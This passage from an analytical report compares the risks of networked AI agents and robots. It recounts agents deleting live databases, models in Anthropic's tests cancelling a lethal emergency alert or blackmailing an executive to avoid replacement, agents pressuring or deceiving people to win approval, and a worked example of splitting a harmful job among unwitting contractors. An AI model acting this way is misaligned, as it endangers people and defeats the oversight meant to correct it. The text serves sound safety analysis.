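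Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested how well LLM agents control a small process in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*. Their laboratory rig had two heaters, one of which was constantly cooled by a fan. The task was to keep the heaters' average temperature at a setpoint. One agent proposed the power for each heater. Other agents checked whether the proposal would bring the temperature closer to the setpoint and whether the power stayed between 0 and 0.3 watts. If a check failed, the first agent received the reason and tried again.

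On the rig, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a conventional controller. In a simulation of the same rig, GPT-3.5's error was 0.62 degrees, about three times the conventional controller's 0.21. The newer GPT-4o did worse in the simulation than GPT-3.5, at 0.82 degrees. Vyas and Mercangöz describe the performance as similar to conventional control, which is fair for the rig but not for the simulation.

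Some of the errors came from poor physical reasoning. In one case, the model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another, it ignored heat loss. In a separate comparison, its temperature forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. These models are old, and current ones may well avoid such mistakes.

The delay is a more serious problem. On the rig, the agents took 34 seconds on average to decide, with a range of 11 to 73 seconds. A PLC that runs ten cycles a second completes 340 in the average time. The heaters stayed at their previous setting while the model worked, so the temperatures in the prompt were out of date by the time it answered. This disrupted the checks and led to more retries, which added to the delay. In the simulation, the researchers avoided the problem by pausing the process while the model worked, but a real boiler can't be paused this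 way.

The models did better on a second task, in which they had to plan a route from a fault back to normal operation through a diagram of permitted states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route every time within five corrections, and took less than five seconds on average. A small LLaMA model succeeded on only 30% of the largest diagrams. The diagrams were random and did not represent a real plant, so the test shows how well the models follow rules of this kind but does not show that they understand a plant's faults.

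Vyas and Mercangöz suggest using language models first as advisers that recommend responses to faults or help with setpoint changes, before giving them direct control. That is close to how companies use them in 2026. Small predictive models already run inside some modern PLCs, as CISA notes, but language models usually work on the business side or make recommendations. Honeywell's building agents still leave the decision to an operator.

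## Software agents: permissions and people as means of action

Many AI agents work through software instead of physical equipment. They answer email, pay invoices and manage rented computers. Each of these actions is a request to another company's software, which usually cannot distinguish an agent's request from a person's. The software checks the credential sent with the request, a password, key or token that shows what the sender may do. Credentials therefore determine most of what such an agent can do.

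In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists the four kinds of access token that the cloud company Railway offers, from broadest to narrowest. An account token gives access to everything in a customer's account. A workspace token gives access to one workspace, and a project token to one project or even a single environment within it, such as a test copy. The fourth kind lets an outside application act for a user with only the permissions that the user has granted. If a customer has three workspaces with four projects each, an agent can delete the data of one project with a project token and of all 12 with an account token.

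### One agent with three permissions

Suppose a small company that rents out holiday flats gives an agent access to its mailbox, payment account and cloud account. The cloud account hosts the booking system, which also issues door codes.

| Permissions | What the agent could bring about |
|---|---|
| Email | Read and send mail in the company's name, delete warnings, reset passwords at services that use this address |
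| Payments | Spend the balance, pay the wrong person, leave a bill unpaid |
| Cloud account | Delete the bookings, change the door codes, shut the system down |
| Email and payments | Hire strangers and pay them |
| Email and cloud account | Delete the bookings and then the provider's message about it |
| Payments and cloud account | Rent many more computers and pay for them |
| All three | Cancel a family's door code, write to tell them the flat is closed, and pay a locksmith to change the lock |

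Email may be the broadest of the three, though it looks the mildest, because many other services send their password resets there. An agent can also use it to work out whom to ask for things. Bhatt points out in *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* that an agent may infer from old messages alone who knows what, who answers fastest and who is likely to comply.

Three permissions make seven combinations, and ten make 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1). An owner who approves permissions one at a time never looks at most of these combinations. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, uses the term "unsafe action chains" for steps that may look harmless individually but cause severe damage together.

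### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program led into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The textbook example is a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler has permission to write to the system's billing file, but its users don't. If a user asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, the compiler overwrites the billing records, and the user doesn't have to break into the system or steal a password.

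At the holiday company, a guest cannot issue refunds but the agent can. If a guest's email contains a prompt injection and the agent follows it, the payment service receives a valid request from an authorised sender. The calendar invitation that opened a flat's windows worked the same way. Language models are especially prone to this because their owner's instructions and a stranger's email both reach them as text.

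The agent's authority also includes its owner's standing with other people. Bhatt notes that an attacker who takes over an agent could use it to ask a colleague to approve a document or an assistant to confirm a transaction. The colleague would then be a second confused deputy, after the agent itself.

### Deletions and outages

An agent can also misuse its authority without an outsider's involvement. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) identifies the agent as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor, and puts the outage at 30 hours.

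The agent had found a Railway token on a developer's machine. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the token was originally for managing web domains, but it was an account token and could delete anything. Nobody had asked for a deletion. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, writes that the agent treated the deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. He concedes that although a narrower token existed, Railway's process did not make it obvious which one to choose.

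Railway recovered the data. OECD's AI-generated summary mentions the loss of all backups, but Abdelwahab explains that they had only disappeared from the customer's dashboard. Customers could not have counted on this recovery. Earlier the same month, another customer lost a storage volume through the same command, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway (2026) has since extended the dashboard's 48-hour recovery period to deletions made this way.

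Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* takes its title from the agent's reply when Crane asked what had happened. The agent wrote that reply after the deletion, in answer to a question, so it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

Amazon Web Services blames its staff for the second case, an outage in December 2025. Its engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but that it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions and a configuration error had widened them.

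Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Storage and databases kept working. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But the permissions don't explain why the deletion happened, since an engineer asked to repair a spending tool would probably have tried something milder first. Amazon has also disputed AI's role in a later series of outages. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference was no longer there by the time staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon says only one of those incidents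 involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described a third deletion, which nobody could undo. An agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, and the backup system had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the producers have to edit the whole season again. The account of the agent's role comes from unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet. TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor".

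An agent told not to make changes can still make them if its permissions allow it. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent during a declared freeze on all changes. The agent still had write access and, as Fortune (2025) reports, wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security products, and the count does not give a rate without the number of agents in use.

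### The server-room test

The deletions above destroyed data, but in one of the simulations in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, a software command could kill a person.

The model played Alex, an AI agent that oversees a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learnt from the emails that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it with a system with different goals. Kyle was then stuck in a server room with lethal levels of oxygen and heat, and an automatic alert went out to the emergency services. Alex could cancel alerts, a power meant for drills and false alarms. The prompt included an instruction to cancel only if certain that an alert was false, and a warning that cancelling would halt the dispatch and could affect the safety of people inside.

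Anthropic tested 16 models across its simulations and reported results for ten of them in this one, with 100 runs each:

| Model | Runs in which it cancelled the alert |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 0% |

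The researchers also ran a control version in which the model had no reason to want Kyle dead. They excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of those runs, reasoning that it had misunderstood the scenario. That makes sense in a study of motives, but for a building's owner, a model that cancels a real alarm because it misunderstood is as dangerous as one that does it on purpose.

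Anthropic calls the scenario "extremely contrived" and does not think anyone would or should set up a current model this way. The prompts left the model little choice except failure or harm. They also put the important facts close together, which may have nudged the model to use all of them. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

The artificial set-up could also have lowered the rates. In a related test where the model could blackmail the executive, Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test. But what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this comparison is weak evidence in either direction. The percentages in the table are best read as proof that these models had no firm rule against a lethal command, not as estimates of how often an agent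 would issue one.

Later retests covered other scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the failures mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, because nearly all the examples were conversations in which the model had no tools. They measured the average misalignment rate across three tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. Including the reasons for behaving well in the examples reduced it to about 3%.

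According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. However, Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, rarely blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in newer models from six developers and found several, including covert sabotage and help with fraud. Neither follow-up gives new results for the server room, so how current models would behave there is an open question.

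In the server-room test, the alert went out automatically and the lethal choice was to cancel it, although *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of agents that cover up crimes, describes that choice as not reporting the emergency. If a rescue crew needs ten minutes and a person can survive for 20, cancelling the alert kills someone who would have been rescued, much as barring the door would. The heat and lack of oxygen do the physical harm, so the agent only has to stop the response.

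In the earlier formula for the loss before intervention, T was the time by which someone has noticed a problem and stopped it. An agent partly controls T if it can cancel alarms, sort them into real and false, or delete a warning from a mailbox. An assessor who takes T from the staff's usual response times would therefore underestimate the possible loss.

### People as actuators

The rescue crew in that test would have opened the door because they received a message with instructions to do so. When a person reliably acts on messages, software that can send those messages can act through that person, much like it would through an actuator.

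Some businesses now sell this as a service. Bhatt describes RentAHuman, a start-up that lets AI agents book people for tasks such as photographing a school building, posting signs on college campuses and visiting a restaurant to report on the food. The photographer and the diner serve mainly as sensors, while the person who posts the signs is an actuator. Bhatt calls the menu of requests an agent can make of people a "Human API", after the interfaces programs use to call one another. Most of Bhatt's examples involve sensing, but the menu also includes moving an object that blocks a security camera.

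Agents can also phone people, including those who never signed up to use them. In early 2026, an agent named Henry, built with the personal-assistant software OpenClaw, obtained a phone number overnight and called its owner to ask for work. Another user's agent reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. Phone calls let an agent get information from many places without moving, and with a payment account it could presumably get errands done there too.

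An agent can also act through people, who can do things its own permissions do not allow. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude, under the name Atlas, found conflicting results in the safety tests of a forthcoming model. A fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it he would go ahead with the release. Atlas answered that it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee named Jenny and encouraged her to take it outside the company. Blocking the agent's messages would not have been enough, because Jenny had a phone and could leave the building. Lynch and colleagues also report that one of the four failures they found was coaching people to disclose confidential information.

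In two cases outside such simulations, a person had the power to approve code, and an agent tried to get that approval through pressure or deceit. Lynch and colleagues recount that a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, which then published an article attacking him to make him change his mind. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute that an Anthropic model had created fake online identities during a cybersecurity test, as part of an attempt to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.

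### The lawsuit over Gemini

A pending lawsuit alleges something much graver, that Google's chatbot Gemini guided Jonathan Gavalas, 36, on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026). Jonathan died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 4 March 2026 (Agraz, 2026), claiming wrongful death and product liability (O'Brien, 2026).

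Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* gives more detail from the complaint, which alleges that Jonathan Gavalas had come to regard the chatbot as his wife and was following its commands to "liberate" it. On 29 September he allegedly went to a storage area near the airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot. The complaint alleges that Gemini had told him to leave no witnesses. No truck arrived. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot gave him other assignments over the next few days and then encouraged his suicide, although he had voiced doubts about dying and the effect on his family.

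Google has responded that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but that AI models are not perfect. The allegations are one side's claims in an undecided case and are not evidence that the events happened as described.

If the allegations are true, a chatbot that controlled no equipment at the airport nearly caused violence there through one person. His judgement did not stop him from going, and there was no attack because the truck did not exist or did not come. Most people would dismiss such instructions at once, but a chatbot with a very large number of users will talk to some who are lonely, ill or deluded. The judgement of a typical user is therefore a poor guide to the worst case.

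### When each person sees only one step

A person's judgement is ordinarily a safeguard. A contractor would almost certainly refuse an agent's request to ruin a store of vaccines. But the agent could ask one contractor to switch off the refrigeration for servicing, another to silence the temperature alarm during the work, and a receptionist to tell callers that the readings are wrong. Each request would be normal during real maintenance. Only someone who knew about all three requests, and knew that no servicing was due, would have good reason to object.

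Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. If 90% of people would refuse the openly harmful job, the first person asked accepts it one time in ten. If each of the three smaller jobs makes only 5% of people suspicious enough to refuse, and they decide independently, all three say yes with probability:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

An agent on a marketplace can also keep asking other people. Even for the openly harmful job, which each person has a 10% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one of 20 people accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Refusing therefore protects the vaccines only if the person also warns someone.

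Lynch and colleagues show a similar weakness in a simulation in which a model had to judge a person's orders. A founder closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to do a series of small office tasks. The model sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and removed that payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment. By then the model had seen the lawyer's instruction and the record of the payment, so it had more information than a hired stranger usually gets. In a similar run, it recognised the problem and refused to send the payout notice.

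Splitting a task among several people also creates risks for the agent. Each extra person may arrive late, misunderstand the request or leave a record of it, and someone on site may notice things the agent failed to hide. The contractor might see that the refrigerator is still full and call the pharmacist. However, people who handle such requests all day become less likely to check them. Bhatt gives the example of a content moderator who receives so many AI-flagged posts that she starts approving them by default.

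The protection a person provides therefore depends on their position as well as their conscience. A pharmacist who must confirm every shutdown knows what is in the refrigerator and whether servicing is due, while the contractor at the switch may have only a work order.

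## Does a body that moves add risk? The arguments

The cases so far suggest that an agent's reach matters more than its ability to move. The argument has four steps:

1. Harm requires an effect on someone or something. It does not require the agent to move.
2. An agent's actuators, tools and permissions fix the effects it can have.
3. Infrastructure already contains powerful actuators that take commands over networks.
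4. An agent can therefore be as dangerous standing still as moving.

The conclusion is only about what is possible. Many stationary agents are harmless, and giving a dangerous one a robot could still make it more dangerous. Some people reject even this limited claim. *Memetic Judo #2*, an essay that collects replies to them, describes them as unconcerned about strong AI "as long as we don't put it inside robot bodies".

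### Harm without motion

The first premise is hard to deny, since a stopped pump can flood a basement and a cancelled alarm can lead to a death. The dispute is whether a system without a body can cause physical harm directly. In *Embodied AI*, a survey of risks and policies, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue that it cannot, because embodied systems can hit, cut and maim people, whereas virtual ones cause harm "but not directly in the physical world".

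The claim is mostly true of their examples of AI without a body, which are chatbots and virtual assistants, but it is doubtful for an agent that runs a boiler. A robot's model moves an arm by sending a command to a motor controller, and a building agent moves a valve in the same way, through a heating controller. Neither needs a person in between. Perlo and colleagues define embodied AI as systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. The agent that ran two chiller plants for Luo and colleagues arguably meets that definition.

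Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who in 2026 announced a research laboratory for the safety of physical AI, define physical AI differently, as any intelligent device that has at least one physical actuator and acts with some autonomy. They give autonomous production systems as an example and exclude AI that acts through people. By this definition, a chemical plant controlled by an AI is physical AI even though it never travels.

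A moving robot has kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed. For a 70 kg robot walking at 1.5 metres per second, that is about 79 joules. A tank that holds ten cubic metres of water ten metres above the ground stores about 980,000 joules, more than 12,000 times as much. But the tank may empty harmlessly into a drain, while the robot can walk up to a particular person and hit them or use a knife. An agent that runs a plant can hurt only people who are near the equipment or depend on it. Mobility therefore affects who can be harmed, even when the energy is small.

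### Hands and the things nobody connected

The second premise works well for a valve, because an assessor can look up which valves an agent may open and what each one does. Infrastructure also does only what its builders designed it to do, so a heating system can make a room too hot or too cold but cannot unscrew a cover or pick up a knife.

A robot with good hands has no such list. Its only formal permission may be to move its own joints, yet it can use keys, tools, chemicals and other machines' control panels. It can do more when someone leaves a screwdriver on a table, without anyone changing a password or approving a request.

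RoboHarm, a benchmark that the research group Robocurve published in September 2026, tested this with real two-armed robots. Three AI systems, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, were told to do five hazardous tasks, including stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that task every time, and the other 14 combinations of model and task produced two refusals in total. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) presumably counts the trials differently, since 22 refusals leave 278 trials, or 93%.

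A robot can stab a doll on a table without travelling. These results are evidence about the risk from robot hands, which a bolted-down arm can also have. Mobility multiplies the number of objects a robot can reach. A fixed arm that extends 0.8 metres covers about 2 square metres of floor. On a base that can drive anywhere in a hall of 2,000 square metres, the same arm covers a thousand times as much. If the hall has one dangerous loose object per 100 square metres, the fixed arm will probably have none within reach, while the mobile one can get to 20.

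The premise therefore needs to include the agent's surroundings, which determine its effects at any moment together with its actuators, tools and permissions. A network agent's surroundings are mostly the equipment its commands control, which someone could in principle list, while those of a mobile robot with hands include everything along its route.

### What robots can do at the end of 2026

That objection assumes that robots have working hands, but robots currently walk much better than they handle objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting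 and details.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus, and taking a part from a conveyor and fitting it onto a cart, and these three tasks account for 30 of its successes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

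In this simulation, moving around was easier than handling objects. A robot that can walk to every cupboard in a building but rarely succeeds in putting a plate in a rack gains much less from walking than the calculation about the hall suggests.

Humanoids have done better on a narrow, well-defined factory task. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning images and instructions into robot movements. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Apollo 2 humanoids used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. The success rate was 96%, but Google, which calls the work a proof of concept, did not give the number of trials, the duration or the working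 speed. If 96% is the rate per bracket, all ten brackets in a set of ten would be placed correctly about two times in three.

The gap may close soon. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in that year but improved sharply afterwards. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Playground calculates that if progress continued as fast as it has since September, the leading system could complete 90% of the most difficult tasks in one prominent test on physical robots within a year, though three months is a short period to extrapolate from.

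A robot's usefulness to a model also depends on how the model controls it. Before the November results, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learnt to move the robot. Similarly, an agent that can change a setpoint in a plant can leave the difficult work to the existing controller.

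### What else a body might add

Writers on physical AI list other differences between robots and disembodied systems. Some of these differences depend on a body that moves, but several apply equally to fixed equipment.

| Claimed difference | Who raises it | Does it need a body that moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible physical harm | Alt and colleagues | No, one actuator is enough |
| Cameras and microphones that travel | Perlo and colleagues | Yes |
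| People trust or grow attached to the machine | Perlo and colleagues | It needs a body, but the body can stay in place |
| The machine can alter its own hardware or build copies | Alt and colleagues | It needs hands or an automated factory |
| Shutdown may require visits to many sites | Alt and colleagues | No, but machines that travel are harder to find and stop |

A body that moves adds risk because it can carry sensors to new places. A security camera records one corridor, while a home robot can take its camera into rooms where nobody would install one. An agent with access to hundreds of fixed cameras can watch more places at once, but only where their owners chose to install them.

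*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo et al., 2026) gives four reasons why embodied systems are harder to secure. A plan can make sense in words and still ignore force or friction. The same action can have different results in different physical states. Small errors grow as they pass between perception, decision and action. Individually safe steps can add up to something unsafe. All four reasons also apply to a chemical plant. For example, opening an inlet valve is harmless when the tank is half empty but may be dangerous when it is nearly full. The reasons distinguish physical systems from purely digital ones, but they don't show that a robot is harder to secure than a plant.

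A body may also make mistakes more likely. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't predict how often a robot would fail in a home.

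This is good evidence that a robot can be more dangerous than its reach alone would suggest. A controller that receives a labelled temperature has less to misunderstand than a robot that has to recognise a knife and a child from camera images. But a stationary agent could have the same weakness if it has to judge from a video feed whether a room is empty before it locks the door. The difficulty comes from perceiving cluttered places, which robots have to do more often.

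Developers are working on the related problem of harmful orders. The Chinese report on Gemini Robotics 2.5 also describes several hundred harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, and an earlier robotics model resisted 82%. The results from Bhamidipaty and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a model that refuses a harmful request in words may still do harm through a robot when it misjudges a scene.

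### Equipment that takes no orders from a network

The third premise is true of many sites, but rarely of all the equipment in them. Intruders have opened circuit breakers over networks, and Google's software ran cooling plants from the cloud. But much equipment has a handwheel, a padlock or a purely mechanical protection. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough, and no command can keep it shut. Even where a controller accepts commands, they may not produce the intended physical result, as in most of the *PLCBench* episodes.

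Mechanical protection limits a network agent much more than it would limit a capable robot. A robot with a technician's hands could turn a handwheel or interfere with a relief valve. Engineers who rely on mechanical protection usually assume that only a person on site could damage it, and that colleagues could see and question that person. A humanoid that staff are used to seeing in the boiler room would weaken that assumption.

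The robot is slower than an agent acting through a network, and it can work at only one site at a time. If a site has 60 valves and the robot needs two minutes to walk to each one and turn it, closing them all takes two hours. If the same valves accept network commands, an agent could send all 60 commands within seconds, and could do the same at ten other sites. Closing the valves at all eleven sites by hand would take eleven robots working for two hours each.

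Large robot fleets would remove some of this disadvantage, but the reason supports the third premise. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding paper of a nonprofit launched in 2026, notes that one compromised model or update channel could affect many robots at once. An agent on a server with access to that channel would control thousands of moving actuators without moving itself, so the robots would be another kind of infrastructure.

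### Persuading people and depending on them

The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that robots remove a bottleneck. To cause harm in the physical world, a language model often has to convince a person to act, and people can refuse, hesitate or give up. A capable robot could gather the materials and carry out the task itself.

The Institute's example is the pending lawsuit over Gemini, which alleges that a man went to intercept a truck near Miami's airport and left when it did not arrive. The Institute says an AI with a robot's body would not have been held back by needing a human. But a robot would have had nothing to intercept either, because no truck came. The case is better evidence that a chatbot may find someone willing to go than that a robot would have succeeded.

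The general point holds even though the example is weak. In the vaccine store described earlier, an agent without access to the refrigeration had to hire a contractor, who might have become suspicious. With a robot that could switch off the refrigerator, or with write access to its controller, the agent would not have needed a person who could refuse. Robots would let an agent operate unconnected equipment without people's help, as it already can with connected equipment. The Institute concedes that, for now, a frontier AI system would "certainly" find it easier to get people to act than to control a robot to the same end.

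A stationary agent would also need people after the harmful act. *Memetic Judo #2* responds to the argument that an AI would probably not turn against humans while it depends on them for its servers and electricity. Pumps wear out, power stations need fuel, and a program cannot replace a failed disk. This dependence is a serious objection to the idea that a stationary agent could take over a society and then do without its people.

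An agent's dependence on people for repairs is a much weaker objection to most of the harms in the earlier sections. It doesn't prevent an agent from deleting a database by mistake. An intruder who controls an agent may not care whether it keeps running. A patient can die within minutes, long before any of the agent's hardware wears out. Dependence restrains an agent only if it plans far enough ahead, wants to keep running, and expects people to notice what it did and withdraw their help.

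*Memetic Judo #2* argues that if an AGI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a dictator, who cannot invade a country alone. This is a fair reply to the claim that acting through others is weak. But dictators depend on soldiers who may refuse orders, and Alt and colleagues regard this as the last check on a coup. They warn that an automated army could reduce the number of people who have to agree from thousands to a few. The comparison therefore supports both sides, since an agent can be powerful without a body of its own, but robots would still remove a restraint on whoever commands them.

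Robots also depend on people to charge them, supply spare parts and repair their hands. Alt and colleagues consider an extreme case in which robots build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. That would end the dependence, but it would require mines, factories, transport and better hands than those of present robots, which cannot reliably load a dishwasher.

### One model in three settings

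Suppose the same model works at a plant that heats a town. In the robot-only setting, it controls a humanoid, and the plant's controllers accept no commands from it. In the network-only setting, it can write to the controllers but has no robot. In the combined setting, it has both. To avoid understating what the robot could do, assume its hands are as good as a technician's, which is not yet true of any robot. The table shows the worst the model could plausibly do in each setting.

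| Setting | In a minute | In a day | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | Injure someone, or press a stop button, within about 90 metres | Damage machines one after another until staff stop it | Quietly weaken equipment during maintenance, if staff keep trusting it |
| Network only | Stop every burner and pump, while relief valves still limit the pressure | Leave the town without heat until staff take manual control | Wear out equipment through poor settings and mislead staff about repairs |
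| Robot and network | Stop the plant and block the person coming to restart it | Defeat a mechanical protection and the controls it backs up | Run and repair the plant almost alone, while staff lose the skill to take over |

In the first minute, an agent with network access can usually do more harm to the town than the robot can, but the robot is more dangerous to anyone standing next to it. The network agent can stop the whole plant in less time than the robot needs to cross the room. The 90 metres is how far the robot can walk in that minute at 1.5 metres per second.

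Over a day, the combination can be much worse than the two separate risks added together. Suppose a pipe bursts only if the pressure gets too high and the relief valve fails to open. Some invented numbers show the effect:

- With network access alone, the agent can raise the pressure, but the relief valve fails only one time in 100. The chance of a burst is 1%.
- With the robot alone, the agent can disable the relief valve, but the controllers let the pressure get too high on only one day in 1,000. The chance that day is 0.1%.
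- With both, the agent can raise the pressure and disable the valve, so a burst is close to certain unless someone intervenes.

The two protections were useful together because a single fault was unlikely to defeat both. An agent with a robot and network access can defeat both by itself. The building agent that dispatches a cleaning robot would be a mild example of such an agent if the robot could do more than clean.

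Over a year, repair becomes important because an agent with only network access eventually needs a person to replace a broken pump, for example, and that person may discover what has been going wrong. An agent with a robot may not need anyone. Alt and colleagues add that when machines take over a process, people lose the practical understanding they would need to run it again. Owners may also rebuild the place around the machines, as they already have in some warehouses and ports. Staff could lose control in these ways even if the agent does nothing hostile.

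Which agent is more dangerous depends on the site. In an old workshop full of hand tools and manual machines, the network-only agent could do almost nothing, while a capable robot could do a great deal. In a modern heating plant at the end of 2026, when robots are still clumsy, network access is the greater danger to anyone outside the robot's immediate surroundings. An agent can therefore be as dangerous standing still as moving, so the fourth step of the argument holds. But the stronger claim that movement adds nothing is false when a robot can use its hands to get past protections that no network command can affect.

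### Form and function in European law

A law could classify AI systems by what they are made of or by what they do. The EU does some of each in its 2023 Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. The regulation defines machinery mainly as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system that does not rely directly on human or animal effort. This definition is based on form but does not require the machine to move from place to place, so it includes pumps and bolted-down robot arms. The regulation also covers some software that performs a safety function for a machine.

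Perlo and colleagues quote a requirement that a machine must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space". An inspector can mark a warehouse robot's movement space on the floor. A program that operates pumps in three towns can have a defined task, but it has no movement space, so a comparable rule would have to limit which controllers it can write to and which values it can send.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This category depends on function and does not require a body, so a program on a distant server can qualify.

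But not every agent that can disrupt infrastructure is a "safety component" under the Act. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. An agent that only tries to save fuel in a town's heating network could leave the town cold, yet it might fall outside that description. Its owner could not be sure, because the Act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that runs the heating of a single office block probably falls outside the category, because it does not manage a public supply.

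The dates for the AI Act are less settled than the one for machinery. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 for the critical infrastructure category and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. An operator therefore has to check the dates in the amended law.

A robot in a power station could fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, an overlap that Perlo and colleagues call confusing. An operator can meet the two storage requirements they describe as contradictory by keeping data on safety decisions for a year, because the Machinery Regulation requires a year and the AI Act requires at least six months. Their comparison of policies shows a larger gap. It has columns for classic robots, autonomous vehicles and virtual agents, and an agent that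 runs a town's heating from a server does not fit neatly into any of them.

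## Verifying an agent that acts over a network

An engineer who approves a mobile robot mainly has to show that it can stop before it hits someone. The distance it needs depends on its speed, its reaction time and its brakes:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

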